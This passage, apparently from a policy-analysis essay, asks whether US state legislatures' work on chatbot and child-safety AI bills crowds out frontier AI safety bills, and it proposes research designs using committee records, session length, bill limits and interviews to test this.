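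Research on other subjects suggests that worry and attention behave differently. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about climate change, but the pandemic did draw attention away from it.

Legislative time is even more limited than public attention. Voters can worry about both teenagers' use of chatbots and engineered viruses, but the time a committee spends on one bill is unavailable for others. Committee chairs, party leaders and governors can also block a bill that the public supports. Utah's HB 286, for example, was reportedly popular with voters but stalled.

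Hoes and Gilardi found that people care more about immediate harms, which may matter more for legislatures than their finding about distraction. A legislator with time for one AI bill has a good electoral reason to choose a chatbot bill. That could crowd out a frontier bill even if voters stayed just as worried about catastrophe.

### How researchers could test for crowding out

A convincing test would follow the same committee over several sessions and check whether frontier bills did worse when the committee received more AI bills on other subjects. Researchers would record whether each frontier bill got a hearing or a vote, and how long it waited. Following one committee removes the lasting differences between states, such as wealth, that complicate the Brookings studies.

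It does not remove the effect of prominence. A frightening incident could bring a committee more chatbot bills and also make its members keener on frontier safety, which would hide any crowding out. A hostile message from Washington could create a false appearance of crowding out by discouraging frontier bills while encouraging legislators to work on child safety.

Session length could help test whether other AI bills crowd out frontier bills, because state law fixes it regardless of what happens in AI. Connecticut's regular session lasts about five months in odd-numbered years and three in even-numbered ones. If other bills use up scarce time, 20 extra AI bills should hurt a frontier bill more in a short session than in a long one. If frontier bills fail because the governor opposes them, session length should matter much less. Comparing sessions in one state is not enough, because the bills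 can differ too. Connecticut's broad AI bill failed in the long session of 2025, and the narrower SB 5 passed in the short session of 2026.

Researchers could also track which bills individual legislators drop. California limits how many bills each legislator may introduce, so a member close to the limit has to give up one bill to file another. If members near the limit dropped frontier bills after taking on chatbot bills, and members well below it did not, that would be good evidence that chatbot bills crowd out frontier bills before they are filed. Drafts and interviews could then confirm why a member dropped a particular bill.

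Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on AI bills. The main obstacle is the small number of frontier bills. Even if 50% of them got a hearing in quiet sessions and only 30% in busy ones, which would be a large effect, the standard formula shows that researchers would need about 90 bills from each kind of session to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about 180 frontier bills in total, far more than states have considered.

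Denford and his co-authors plan to repeat their analysis of which bills pass after the 2026 sessions end. That will add a second year of results, but without data on committees' time, the repeat analysis will have the same trouble identifying congestion.

Researchers would have a larger sample if they studied whether technology bills in general crowd each other out. They could test, for example, whether a surge of social media bills delayed privacy bills in the same committees. For frontier safety itself, interviewing committee chairs and their staff is more practical for now, especially in Nebraska, where a chatbot bill may have crowded out LB 1083.
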